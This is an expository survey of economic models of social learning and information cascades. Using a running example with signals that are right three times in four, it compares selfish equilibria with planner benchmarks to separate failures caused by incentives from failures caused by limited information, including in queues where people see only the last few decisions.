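# Learning from others in networks: do incentives or information limit it?

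## How to tell a failure of incentives from a failure of information

Social learning means forming beliefs and choosing actions after watching what others do, seeing how it turned out, or talking to them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys thirty years of theory on it. Its examples include patients who turn down a good donor kidney because earlier patients in the queue turned it down, and voters who rally to the winner of an early primary. Economists began to model such chains of observation in the early 1990s, and soon found that fully rational people can keep getting a question wrong even when they jointly hold enough evidence to settle it.

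People in a network may learn poorly from one another because of incentives or because of information. A person who picks the action that looks best to her has no reason to care what others learn from her choice. A choice between two actions can also convey very little, so the group might do badly even if a benevolent planner told everyone how to behave. Payments or persuasion might fix the incentive problem, while the information problem requires new ways to communicate. To tell the two apart, researchers keep the signals and actions fixed and compare what self-interested people achieve with what such a planner could achieve.

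### The common setting

An unknown state is initially H or L with equal probability. Each person receives a private signal about the state and then chooses action H or L. She earns 1 if her action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Others see her action but never her signal. In the example used throughout, each signal is right with probability 0.75, independently of the other signals given the state.

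Each person's payoff in these models depends only on her own action and the state, so other people's choices affect her only through the information they reveal. That excludes traffic jams, fashions and price wars, where other people's choices affect payoffs directly. People also don't see their payoffs along the way, so they have no reason to try an action just to learn how well it works. In some versions, people act once each, in sequence; in others, the same people act repeatedly, with a new signal every period, and a network determines who sees whom.

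The natural unit of evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable a signal is in one state than in the other. With it, Bayes' rule becomes addition:

log [P(H | s) / P(L | s)] = log [P(H) / P(L)] + log [P(s | H) / P(s | L)]

An h signal (one that points to H) is three times as probable in state H as in state L, so it adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the log odds of H. An l signal subtracts the same amount, so only the difference between the number of h and l signals matters. Someone who knew of four h signals and one l signal would have log odds of 3.30, which means odds of 27 to 1 and a probability of 0.964 for state H. One signal of each kind would leave her at even odds.

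These signals are bounded because no single one is worth more than 1.10. Signals are unbounded when arbitrarily strong ones can occur, even if only very rarely. For example, a measurement with bell-curve error is unbounded because an extreme reading can favour one state by any margin.

### Strong signals, silent actions

"Informative" can describe how strong a person's private signal is or how much of that signal her action reveals. The two meanings are easily confused. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the example of a queue that begins with Ann, Bob and Carol, and a short calculation from it shows how much the two can differ.

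Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it, and her action conveys the full 1.10 to anyone watching. Suppose she chooses H. If Bob has an h signal, he chooses H too. If he has an l signal, the evidence balances exactly and he tosses a coin. Bob therefore chooses H with probability 0.875 in state H and 0.625 in state L, a ratio of 1.4, so his choice of H conveys 0.34. He chooses L with probability 0.125 in state H and 0.375 in state L, so that choice conveys the full 1.10 in the other direction. Bob's signal is equally strong in both cases, but his action conveys less than a third of that strength when he agrees with Ann and all of it when he disagrees.

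Now suppose that both chose H. Carol starts from 1.10 plus 0.34, which is more than an l signal can cancel, so she chooses H whatever her signal. This starts an information cascade, in which actions no longer depend on private signals. Carol has as much private information as Ann did, but Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from her action. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) make the general point in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* that the more precise the social information a rational person receives, the more she relies on it and the less her action reveals.

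### Four levels of performance

The best case is the public-signal benchmark, in which everyone sees every signal. The dictating planner ranks second. This planner chooses everyone's decision rule, which specifies what to do after each possible signal and set of observed actions, but cannot see the signals or open a new line of communication. The incentive-bound planner ranks third, and can only control what people see, or offer them money, before they choose for themselves. Equilibrium without a planner ranks last. In equilibrium, no one gains by changing only their own strategy.

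The same queue, with Dan and Eve added, shows what separates these levels. One improvement is free. If Bob follows his own signal when the evidence balances, instead of tossing a coin, he is right just as often, and Carol's chance of being right rises from 0.80 to 0.84. Suppose everyone breaks ties that way. The chances of a right action are then:

| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
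| Earlier signals are public | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.896 |
| Each person acts for herself | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.879 |
| A planner orders Carol to follow her own signal | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.844 | 0.896 |

No decision rules can match the results with public signals (the top row). When Ann and Bob have both chosen H and Carol has an l signal, her best guess is H, but choosing H hides her signal from Eve. If Carol follows her signal instead, Eve does as well as she would with public signals, but Carol does worse. The gap between public signals and the dictating planner therefore measures what the group loses because people have to infer each other's signals from their actions.

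That loss depends on each state having only one best action. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, points out that with two equally good actions per state and binary signals, a person could use her choice between the two best actions for the state she believes is true to reveal her signal. Nobody would have to choose an action she believed was worse in order to communicate, and people would learn as fast as if they saw their neighbours' signals directly.

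The order to Carol also shows how incentives matter. It lowers her probability of being right by 0.094 and raises Eve's by only 0.018, so it reduces the expected number of right actions in a queue of five. But the people behind Eve also gain, and by the ninth person the expected number of right actions is higher with the order than without it. Carol would still not act this way without the order, because in the one case where it changes her action, it lowers her probability of being right from 0.75 to 0.25. The benefit to later people that she ignores is the information externality.

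An incentive-bound planner could get the same result in this queue. The planner could hide Ann's and Bob's choices from Carol, leaving her with only her own signal, or offer her a subsidy for going against them. If being right is worth 1, any subsidy between 0.50 and 0.93 makes her choose L after an l signal and H after an h signal. The equilibrium therefore falls short because of an incentive problem, which ordinary instruments can fix.

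Brandl and colleagues identify a class of signals for which a planner who dictates people's choices can keep the expected number of mistakes finite. For these signals, a planner who can only disclose information and offer subsidies from a finite budget cannot do this whenever people left alone would fail. The gap between what the two planners achieve measures the part of the incentive problem that disclosure and finite subsidies cannot fix.

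Economists also use the dictating planner as a benchmark outside social learning. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, study economies in which people's choices directly affect one another's payoffs. They define their benchmark as the best society could do if nobody could pool or pass on information. They argue that comparing equilibrium with this benchmark isolates the gap between private and social incentives. Comparing equilibrium with the best society could do if signals were public would mix that gap with the loss from being unable to share information.

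### When everyone shares the planner's aim

Another way to run the test is to leave the decisions with individuals and change what they want. Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry on the economic theory of teams, defines a team as a set of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Pratt and Zeckhauser, writing about incentives in organisations, conclude that team members automatically cooperate in the team's best plan, within the limits on sharing information.

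To prove this, suppose that under the planner's best plan, one person could raise the shared payoff by changing her own rule while everyone else carried on as before. The planner could have assigned her that rule and left the others reading her actions in the old way, which would have made a better plan than the best one, a contradiction. So the best plan is an equilibrium among people who share the planner's aim, and conflicting interests cannot explain whatever it fails to achieve. *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (Smith and Sørensen, 2005) gives a version of this proof for people who act one after another.

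The argument allows people to favor themselves. Smith and Sørensen's decision-makers discount the future, so each gives her own payoff more weight than any later person's. A planner looking ahead from the same point in the queue would use the same weights, which is all the argument requires.

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, applied the same logic to voting. A Condorcet jury theorem states that voters who want the same thing but hold different evidence do better on average as a group than any one of them would alone. If three voters each have a signal with accuracy 0.75, the majority is right with probability 0.844. The classic versions assume that everyone votes sincerely, for whatever her own evidence favours, but a strategic voter might not. McLennan showed that whenever sincere voting delivers the theorem's result,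 some equilibrium among rational voters does too.

"Some equilibrium" is a real limitation, because people can end up in a worse one. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol all care only about the total number of right actions. Bob copies Ann regardless of his own signal, and Carol, knowing this, ignores Bob. Each is then right with probability 0.75. Nobody can improve the total alone, because Carol would still ignore Bob if he used his signal, and she has nothing to learn from him while he only copies Ann. If both changed at once, Carol would be right with probability 0.844. Shared aims guarantee that the best plan is stable once people are following it, but not that they will find it.

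The principle also does not carry over to selfish people. Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, stress that the social optimum in their queue need not be an equilibrium when each person cares only about herself, and they design payments that make it one.

### The verdict depends on what the planner wants

"The best a planner could do" is only defined relative to an objective. The literature uses at least four objectives, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same group.

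Smith, Sørensen and Tian have the planner maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, with a discount factor below one that gives each later person less weight. When signals are bounded, even this planner eventually lets people stop using their signals, and sometimes they settle on the wrong action. The probability that they do falls to zero only as the discount factor approaches one. In the 2005 version, Smith and Sørensen concluded that herding comes from the difficulty of signalling through finitely many actions, not from selfishness. That seems to be why herds occur at all, but selfish people herd more readily than this planner would want, so incentives still cause part of the loss.

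A planner who cares only about whether people choose correctly in the long run has an easier problem. In a queue where everyone sees the whole history, the planner could order the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and later such people to follow their own signals, and everyone else to follow the majority of those people's choices so far. The evidence would grow without limit, even though the share of people told to ignore others' choices would shrink toward zero. Selfish people with the same signals can get stuck on the wrong action permanently, so by this standard incentives cause the failure.

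Patience can matter more than selfishness. In *On Learning with Finite Memory*, Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2012) consider a queue with bounded signals in which each person sees only the last few decisions. If each person sees at least two, there are decision rules that make the probability of a right decision tend to one. But if each person instead maximises a discounted sum of correct decisions across the queue, that convergence fails in every equilibrium, even though people care about those who come after them. By the common-interest argument, a planner with the same discounted objective would fail too.

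The third objective is to keep the expected total number of mistakes finite. Learning that does so is efficient in the sense used by the economists Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille. With public signals, the total is finite even when each signal is right only three times in four. When people see only others' actions, no plan can keep it finite with those same signals. Anyone whose action depends on her signal errs with probability at least 0.25, so if the total is finite, there can be only finitely many such people. But their signals could all be wrong, and then everyone who relies on them errs, so the expected total is infinite. The planner who succeeded in the long run therefore fails on this objective, and the failure is one of information.

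The fourth objective, which applies when the same people act repeatedly, is to raise the learning rate of the slowest learner. A person's chance of a mistake falls roughly as e^(−rt), where t is the number of periods and r is her learning rate. A person alone with signals of accuracy 0.75 learns at rate 0.144, and ten such people who all saw one another's signals would learn at 1.44. Brandl proves that if people see others' actions but not their signals, no strategies can lift the slowest learner's rate above 0.549, however large the group, so this ceiling is a limit of information. The ceiling applies only to the slowest learner. If half the group acts only on its latest signal, and so never learns, the other half can learn from those actions at a rate that grows with the size of the group.

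## One decision each, with the whole history visible

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the model behind the queue of Ann, Bob and Carol, in which each person sees every earlier decision. Banerjee (1992) independently reached similar conclusions in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

Banerjee's opening example has 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Before anyone gets a signal, A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people then get signals that favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she relies on the original 51 percent and picks A. She would have picked A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision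 she did. All 100 end up at A. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after her. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm that the second person does to the rest, which is another name for the information externality.

### A lead of two

If signals again have accuracy 0.75 and people break ties by following their own signal, each action reveals a signal until one action has been chosen two more times than the other. A single contrary signal then cannot change the next person's choice, so a cascade starts, as it did at Carol's turn.

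Starting from a lead of zero, the next two people both get right signals with probability 9/16 and both get wrong ones with probability 1/16. Otherwise their signals differ and the lead returns to zero. The first pair to agree starts the cascade, which is therefore wrong with probability 1/16 divided by 10/16, or 1/10. A cascade takes 3.2 people to start on average, and fewer than one queue in 100 has no cascade after ten people. A crowd of a million does no better than a crowd of 20, because nobody adds any information after the cascade starts.

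The chance of a wrong cascade depends a good deal on how people break ties. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch let people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, and their formula then gives a 0.19 probability that the cascade is wrong.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that everyone from the third person on may be better off if the first person's signal is slightly less accurate. Suppose Ann's signal is right with probability 0.76, while everyone else's is right with probability 0.75. Bob then ignores his own signal and copies her, as does everyone after him, so the whole queue is right with probability 0.76. If Ann's accuracy is 0.74 instead, Bob follows his own signal, and the crowd settles on the right action with probability 0.86.

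A cascade is also easy to break. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues compare it to a car that has stopped at the edge of a cliff. Even after a million people have chosen H, their choices give only as much evidence for H as two signals. If one l signal becomes public, the next person with an l signal of her own is back at even odds and chooses L. In the 1992 paper's calculations, with ties decided by coin toss, the 1,000th person is in a right cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raises that to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98. A planner who dictates choices has no public signals to release, but can order people to act in ways that have the same effect.

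### Bounded and unbounded signals

Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, asked what happens with signals of any strength. Their answer uses the public odds, the odds that someone who saw only the actions would give.

If the true state is H, Bayes' rule implies that the public odds on L stay the same when averaged over what might happen next. These odds start at 1. In the running example, they end at 9 if the crowd herds on L and at 1/9 if it herds on H, so their average stays at 1 only if a herd on L has probability 1/10. More generally, the odds on the wrong state reach M to 1 with probability at most 1/M. The risk of a wrong herd therefore depends on how confident people must be before they ignore their own signals.

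When signals are bounded, a crowd can get stuck on the wrong action because some finite level of confidence outweighs any signal a person could get. No finite level is enough when signals are unbounded, and public beliefs can then settle only at certainty about the true state. Selfish people therefore all end up choosing the right action, and a planner who cares only about the long run cannot improve on that outcome.

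When signals are unbounded, a herd forms without a cascade. A cascade never starts because the next person might always get a signal strong enough to make her dissent. But anyone who breaks with a long run of H choices must have very strong evidence for L, and the next person knows this, so a single dissenter swings public opinion. Since public opinion eventually settles, these swings can't continue forever, and at some point everyone makes the same choice.

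The paper shows that learning can also stop when people want different things. If some people want to match the state, others want to mismatch it, and nobody can tell who is who, public beliefs can settle at a point where the share of people choosing each action would be the same in both states. Observers then learn nothing from the actions, even though everyone still uses her own signal. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning. It cannot happen in the running example, where everyone wants to match.

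### Forcing people to reveal their signals

With bounded signals and a crowd of 1,000, the expected number of mistakes is 100.5 if everyone acts in her own interest. Nearly all of them come from the one queue in ten that herds on the wrong action.

A planner could instead order the first 21 people to follow their own signals, and everyone else to follow the majority of those 21. Each of the 21 is wrong with probability 0.25, so together they make 5.25 mistakes on average. The majority of their signals is wrong with probability 0.0064, so the other 979 people make 6.3 mistakes on average. The total is 11.5, about a ninth of the equilibrium figure. The best size for the first group is 29, which reduces the total to just below nine.

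Banerjee suggested getting this result by keeping the first n people from seeing anyone else's choice. Smith and colleagues object that this wastes information. If the first eight people all choose H, making another 13 reveal their signals does more harm than good. A better plan has people follow their own signals until one action leads by a fixed margin, and then lets everyone herd. For 1,000 people, the best fixed margin is seven. Reaching it takes 14 people on average, and the resulting herd is wrong in one of every 2,188 queues.

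| Rule for a crowd of 1,000 | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| Each person acts for herself | 100.5 |
| The first 21 follow their own signals, the rest follow their majority | 11.5 |
| People follow their own signals until one action leads by seven | 3.9 |
| All earlier signals are public | 1.5 |

People make 99 more mistakes in equilibrium than they would if signals were public. The planner can prevent all but about two and a half of these without any new channel of communication, so by this count the failure is almost entirely due to incentives. The share due to incentives grows with the number of people. Ten times as many people make ten times as many mistakes in equilibrium, but only about one more mistake under the best margin.

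A planner facing an endless queue can avoid permanent mistakes with ever rarer revealers, as in the example of the 10th, 100th and 1,000th people. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) show in *How fragile are information cascades?* that under the best policy, the person in position t follows her own signal with probability c/t, for some constant c. Her probability of making a mistake then also falls in proportion to 1/t.

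The reason is a trade-off: with fewer people revealing their signals, the evidence would be less reliable, and with more, the revealers' own mistakes would dominate. By position t, roughly c times the logarithm of t people have revealed their signals. The chance that their combined evidence misleads the person in position t therefore shrinks like a power of t, and it shrinks faster when c is larger. Once c is large enough, most of the remaining risk is that she is one of the people told to ignore the others.

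### A planner who discounts later people

With u(n) for the payoff of the nth person and δ for the discount factor, the planner that Smith and colleagues study maximises the expected value of

(1 − δ) × [u(1) + δu(2) + δ²u(3) + …]

With δ = 0, only the current person counts, and the planner's rule is the one that selfish people already follow. With δ = 0.99, the total weight equals that of 100 people who each count as much as the current person. The discount factor can also represent the probability that another person follows. The sum in brackets is then the expected total payoff of a queue that might end after any person.

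Smith and colleagues solve this problem by treating the whole queue as one person running experiments. In each period she picks a decision rule, and a machine observes the signal and takes the action that the rule prescribes. She sees the action, which is the result of the experiment, but not the signal. If the rule chooses H regardless of the signal, the experiment has only one possible result, so she learns nothing from it.

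Wrong herds belong to a family of older results about experimentation. In the economist Michael Rothschild's 1974 model, a monopolist tries two prices without knowing how well the product will sell at each. She eventually settles on one price, which with positive probability is the less profitable one. Experimenting lowers her profit now and can raise it later, so if she discounts the future, she stops before she is certain which price is better. Selfish herding is the extreme case, in which the experimenter gives the future no weight.

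The cascade set contains the public beliefs at which the planner wants the same action whatever the next signal is. Smith and colleagues prove that this set shrinks as δ rises, because information about the state is worth more to a planner who cares more about later people. With bounded signals, the set never disappears while δ is below one. When the crowd is almost certain of H, making someone reveal her signal adds nearly 0.25 mistakes on average. It can prevent at most the discounted mistakes that a herd on H would make, and when the crowd is certain enough, there are fewer of those than it adds.

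With two equally accurate signals, the planner's best rule is simple: people follow their own signals until the public belief enters the cascade set. In the running example, this means waiting for a certain lead. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and H leads by two. Letting everyone herd costs 1.00 discounted mistakes, while waiting for a lead of three costs 0.77. At a lead of three, herding costs 0.36, and making one more person reveal her signal would raise the cost to 0.52, so the planner stops there. The same comparison for other discount factors gives:

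| Discount factor | Lead at which the planner allows a herd | Probability that the herd is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish people) | 2 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.6% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.41% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.046% |

The planner's rule is the same as the selfish one for discount factors up to about 0.83. As the discount factor rises within that range, the boundary of the cascade set moves, but public beliefs in this example can only jump from one lead to the next, so a small change in the boundary often doesn't change what people do.

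### Paying the people whom others imitate

In Smith and colleagues' model, the planner gets selfish people to follow the rule by paying each person for what her action adds to the payoffs of those who choose after her. That amount depends on the state, which the planner never observes. But the next person's action is a clue to the state, since she is more likely to choose H when the state is H. The planner can therefore set one payment if the next person chooses H and another if she chooses L, so that the average payment is right in each state.

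With two actions taken in their usual order, a person is paid more if the next person makes the same choice, as long as neither the current belief nor the belief after the action is in the cascade set. Smith and colleagues compare this to academia, which rewards authors for citations.

The running example shows why imitation is a useful test. Suppose Ann and Bob have both chosen H and the planner wants Carol to follow her own signal. The planner offers her a prize if she chooses L and Dan then chooses L too. Carol expects Dan to choose L with probability 0.375 if she has an l signal, but only 0.268 if she has an h signal. The prize is worth more to her when she has evidence against the crowd, and any prize between 1.34 and 3.46 makes her follow her signal. A flat subsidy for choosing L also works here, but it is worth the same to her whichever signal she has.

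Sometimes a planner wants behaviour that payments based only on the action cannot produce. When δ is high, the best rule may have people choose L after signals that favour H and H after signals that favour L, because others can infer just as much from the reversed choices and people make fewer mistakes this way at some beliefs. The planner may even want some people to take an action that is slightly worse in both states, because a third action lets people reveal more about their signals.

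### Leaning against popular actions

The shrinking cascade set describes when people should stop herding. Smith and colleagues also ask how people should act before any herd forms. A selfish person chooses H whenever she thinks H is more likely than L, however popular H already is. The planner often wants her to demand stronger evidence for H as H becomes more popular, which Smith and colleagues call contrarian behaviour.

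Smith and Sørensen's 2005 working paper gives the example of a professor and a student. Both get signals of continuously varying strength, and the student sees the professor's choice before making her own. The professor cares only about whether the student chooses correctly. If both initially think H has probability 0.7, the professor should choose H only if his own signal leaves that probability above 0.60. If they start at 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.75. A selfish professor would use 0.5 in both cases. When H is already likely, choosing L surprises the student and changes her beliefs more, so the professor should be more willing to choose it.

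The result requires the signal's log-likelihood ratio to have a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm curves downward throughout, as a bell curve's does. Smith and colleagues show that this condition is equivalent to the following property: if two observers see the same action, the one who was more confident of H beforehand remains more confident afterwards.

This rule fails when signals have only two values. If the public probability of H is exactly 0.75, a person who breaks ties with her own signal chooses H only after an h signal, so her choice raises the probability to 0.90. If it is 0.76, she chooses H regardless of her signal, so the probability stays at 0.76, below the 0.90 reached from a lower starting point.

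This also explains why cascades appear so readily in the running example. When the condition holds, public beliefs that start outside the selfish cascade set can approach it but never enter it. People still herd, and with bounded signals they can herd on the wrong action, but each action still carries a little information. Contrarian behaviour, in the sense of a gradually rising threshold, cannot appear in the running example. The planner's only correction there is to make people follow their signals at leads where selfish people would already be herding.

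### Finite actions or selfishness?

The 2005 paper attributes herding to people's limited means of signalling, "and not to their selfishness", because even a planner who discounts the future allows some wrong herds. An earlier 1997 draft by Smith and Sørensen claimed more narrowly that people's lack of concern for their successors affects how incomplete learning is but not whether it is incomplete.

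The results support the narrower claim. In the running example, moving from selfish people to a planner with a discount factor of 0.99 cuts the probability of a wrong herd from 10 percent to 0.41 percent. Selfishness therefore accounts for about 96 percent of the wrong herds.

The remaining 0.41 percent vanishes as the discount factor approaches one, even with the same two actions, so finite actions alone do not explain it either. Conversely, Banerjee notes that selfish people learn the truth if each can choose from a continuous range and her choice reveals exactly what she knows. With bounded signals, a wrong herd requires both actions too coarse to reveal people's signals and someone who gives the present more weight than the future. That person can be the discounting planner or a selfish person, who gives the future no weight.

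Smith and Sørensen reply that an objective based only on long-run average payoffs is too restrictive, because it puts no weight on what happens to people now. The objection is fair for the endless queue, where the planner can sacrifice any finite number of people without lowering the long-run average. It is weaker for the crowd of 1,000, where a revealer's mistake counts as much as anyone else's. Even with those mistakes counted, the planner avoids 96 percent of the mistakes that selfish people make.

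That planner also accepts a small risk of a wrong herd, even when everyone counts equally, because a revealer can help only the people still to come. In the running example, the planner's rule is to herd at a lead of seven, both for a crowd of 1,000 who all count equally and for an endless queue with a discount factor of 0.999. If the discount factor is the chance that the queue continues, some wrong herds remain because the planner doesn't know how many people will benefit from another signal. If it reflects a judgement that later people's mistakes matter less, they remain because of that judgement. Banerjee's standard rules out such a judgement, since it is based on what people would choose before they knew their places in the queue.

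## One decision each, seeing only the last few people

When everyone can see every earlier decision, a planner can use evidence that people revealed hundreds of places back. Drakopoulos and colleagues instead study a queue in which each person gets a bounded signal and sees only the decisions of the K people just ahead of her. The planner chooses a rule for each position, and the rules may differ.

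The model grew out of an older problem studied by the information theorist Thomas Cover, who asked how well one person could learn from an endless series of signals if she could store only one of a few values between signals. A queue with K = 1 is much the same problem, because each person passes only one decision to the next.

### Two meanings of learning

Learning is almost sure if, with probability one, everyone from some point on chooses the right action. Learning in probability is weaker. It requires only that the nth person's chance of being right approach one as n grows, so occasional mistakes can continue forever.

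With bounded signals, no decision rules achieve almost sure learning, whatever K is. To prove this, Drakopoulos and colleagues suppose that the state is H and that everyone chooses H from some point on. The sequences of decisions that end in an unbroken run of H can be put in a numbered list, so at least one of them must have positive probability. The chances that each successive person departs from that sequence must then add up to a finite number. In the running example, no signal is more than three times as likely in one state as in the other, so the chances of departure in state L are at most three times as large and also add up to a finite number. The same sequence therefore has positive probability in state L, where its endless run of H is wrong.

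The proof doesn't use the limit on what people see, so it also covers the full-history queue. It also extends the earlier result about the expected number of mistakes from signals of accuracy 0.75 to all bounded signals, because if that number were finite, mistakes would eventually stop with probability one, which is almost sure learning.

When people see the whole history, a planner can achieve learning in probability with the randomly chosen revealers of Peres and colleagues. Revealers in fixed positions, such as the 10th, 100th and 1,000th, would not achieve it, because each of them is wrong with probability 0.25 however far down the queue she stands. Cheng, Hann-Caruthers and Tamuz (2018), in *A Deterministic Protocol for Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, achieved it without random draws. They divide the queue into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with one revealer in each group. The signals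 of the earlier revealers, read as the digits of a binary number, determine who the next revealer is. With signals of accuracy 0.75, nobody in the tenth group has more than a 0.075 chance of being the revealer. But people need to see the whole history to work out whose actions to trust.

### Seeing one person

When K is 1, no decision rules achieve learning, even in probability. The engineer Jack Koplowitz proved this for two-valued signals, and Drakopoulos and colleagues extended it to all bounded signals. They treat the queue as a two-state Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. Here the state is the last decision, H or L, which the next person either repeats or switches.

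Suppose some set of rules worked. In state L, the chance that someone who sees L switches to H must shrink to zero, or right decisions would keep turning into wrong ones. But the sum of these chances along the queue must be infinite. If it were finite, it would be finite in state H too, because bounded signals keep the two sums within a fixed ratio. Switches from L to H would then stop in both states and decisions would settle permanently, which would be almost sure learning and is impossible.

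Suppose we divide the queue into stretches, each just long enough for the chances of a switch from L to H to add up to the same modest amount. If people in a stretch readily switch from H back to L, then in state H there is a fixed chance that the stretch starts at H, moves to L and is still there at the end. If they rarely switch back, then in state L there is a fixed chance that it starts at L and ends at H. The planner cannot avoid both problems, so the probability of a mistake never falls below some positive minimum.

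The running example shows how little people can learn this way. If everyone breaks ties by following her own signal, Bob follows his signal and Carol, who sees only Bob, follows hers. No matter how many people decide, each is right with probability 0.75. A planner can raise this to 0.81 by alternating two rules. People in odd positions copy a predecessor who chose H and otherwise follow their own signals, while people in even positions copy a predecessor who chose L and otherwise follow theirs. Selfish people would follow these rules, because neither rule ever makes anyone choose an action she thinks is less likely to be right. But even the planner can't get close to certainty, so when K is 1, people fail to learn because they have too little information.

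### Seeing two people

When K is at least 2, a planner can achieve learning in probability. A single decision can only record the current guess, so any change of guess depends on one signal. Two decisions can also record whether the guess is being tested. LL and HH represent a settled guess, and LH and HL represent a test. The planner can therefore require several signals in a row before the guess changes, and k consecutive h signals are 3^k times as likely in state H as in state L.

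Drakopoulos and colleagues divide the queue into blocks that alternate between testing L and testing H. In a block that tests L, everyone chooses H if the guess is H. If the guess is L and the first person has an h signal, she starts a search with probability 1/m in the mth pair of blocks. If no search starts, everyone chooses L. Blocks that test H work the same way with the actions reversed.

With the signals of the running example, each block in the 100th pair has five people, followed by one person who links it to the next block. A successful search for H goes like this:

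| Position in the block | Last two decisions | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | L, L | h, and the 1-in-100 draw comes up | H |
| Second | L, H | ignored | L |
| Third | H, L | h | H |
| Fourth | L, H | ignored | L |
| Fifth | H, L | h | H |
| Link | L, H | ignored | H |

The next block starts with HH, so the guess has changed. The second and fourth people choose L regardless of their signals because two H decisions in a row would look like a settled guess. If the third person had an l signal, she would choose L. The last two decisions would then be LL, and everyone left in the block would choose L too.

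If the current guess is L, this block changes it with probability 0.0042 in state H and 0.00016 in state L, a ratio of 27. If three signals were always enough, the probability of a wrong guess would settle at 1/28. The required run therefore gets longer, but very slowly, reaching two signals at the 8th pair of blocks, three at the 55th and four at the 2,981st.

Under this schedule, the chance of a correct change shrinks roughly like 1/(m (log m)^0.4). Those chances add up to infinity, so a wrong guess is certain to be replaced eventually. The chance of a wrong change shrinks roughly like 1/(m (log m)^2), and those chances add up to a finite number, so wrong changes eventually stop. The guess at the start of each block therefore settles on the truth with probability one. The decisions never settle, because searches continue forever, but the chance that any given person is part of a search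 tends to zero.

The authors call the scheme "only of theoretical interest" because errors fall so slowly, and they think slow learning is largely unavoidable in such a queue. In the running example, the guess is still wrong with probability 0.14 after about 400 people, 0.05 after 35,000 and 0.015 after 140 million. With the full history, letting people herd at a lead of seven brings that probability below 0.0005 after an average of 14 people. A planner who cares only about the long run would rate the two plans equally good at getting people to the truth.

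The scheme also needs people to observe decisions perfectly. *Hypothesis Testing in Feedforward Networks with Broadcast Failures* (2012) considers people who decide in sequence, where each decision may be randomly erased or flipped before others see it. In that setting, no decision strategy drives the probability of error to zero if people see only a bounded number of predecessors.

### Knowing one's place in the queue

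The link and the second person in the table both see L followed by H, but they choose differently because they know where they stand. That knowledge is essential. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out the best that someone can do with a memory of m values if she must update it in the same way after every signal. When the two states are equally likely, her long-run probability of error cannot fall below

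1 / (γ^((m − 1)/2) + 1)

where γ is the highest likelihood ratio of any signal divided by the lowest. In the running example these are 3 and 1/3, so γ is 9. K visible decisions can form 2^K patterns, which play the role of the memory. If everyone in the queue used the same rule, the probability of error would therefore be at least 1/4 when K is 1, 1/28 when K is 2 and 1/2,188 when K is 3.

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, describe how to get arbitrarily close to Hellman and Cover's limit. The memory works like a counter that moves up after strong evidence for one state and down after strong evidence for the other. It leaves either end only when a contrary signal coincides with a rare random draw, so it spends most of its time at the ends, where the guess is most reliable.

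Cover had already shown that the floor disappears if the rule can change over time. His scheme uses a memory of four values to store a guess and whether the current test is still going. Each test requires a run of identical signals, the required runs get longer over time, and a successful run sets the guess. Koplowitz later showed that three values are the minimum needed.

Cover noted that someone outside must supply the time for such a rule. Berg and colleagues add that a person who kept count herself would need unlimited memory. In the queue, the planner supplies the count by assigning a rule to each position. The positive result for K = 2 therefore relies on this count as well as the two decisions each person sees.

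People in the queue also have to communicate through the same decisions that the planner wants them to get right. In Cover's problem, the memory can hold any value during a test without causing a mistake, because only the guess counts. This difference is why Drakopoulos and colleagues make searches rare, and why Cover's guess can converge with probability one while the decisions in the queue cannot.

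### People who care about those behind them

A planner can make people learn when K is 2. Drakopoulos and colleagues also asked whether people would learn unaided if they cared about those behind them. In their model, each person maximises the expected discounted number of right decisions from her own onward, giving a weight of 1 to her own decision, δ to the next person's, δ² to the one after that, and so on. Their Theorem 4 states that for any K and any discount factor δ below one, no equilibrium achieves learning in probability.

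To see why, suppose some equilibrium did. Someone far down the queue who sees K decisions for H is then almost certain that H is right, and no bounded signal can change her mind. If she chooses H, the people behind her will almost certainly keep choosing H for a long time, so her payoff is close to the highest possible, 1/(1 − δ). If she chooses L, her own decision is almost certainly wrong. Even if everyone behind her is right, her payoff is close to δ/(1 − δ), which is 1 lower. So beyond some position, everyone who sees K decisions for H chooses H whatever her signal, and likewise for L. Decisions would then settle permanently on the right action, which is impossible.

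With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the people behind her together count as much as 99 people. Suppose they would all choose H if she did. Once the chance that H is wrong falls below 1 in 101, she won't choose L even if that would guarantee that everyone behind her chose correctly.

The usual reading is that incentives prevent learning, because a planner can make people learn but even altruistic people fail to when left to themselves. Drakopoulos and colleagues introduce the model to better understand selfish behaviour. They conclude that altruistic people end up closer to selfish people than to a queue whose rules an engineer has designed.

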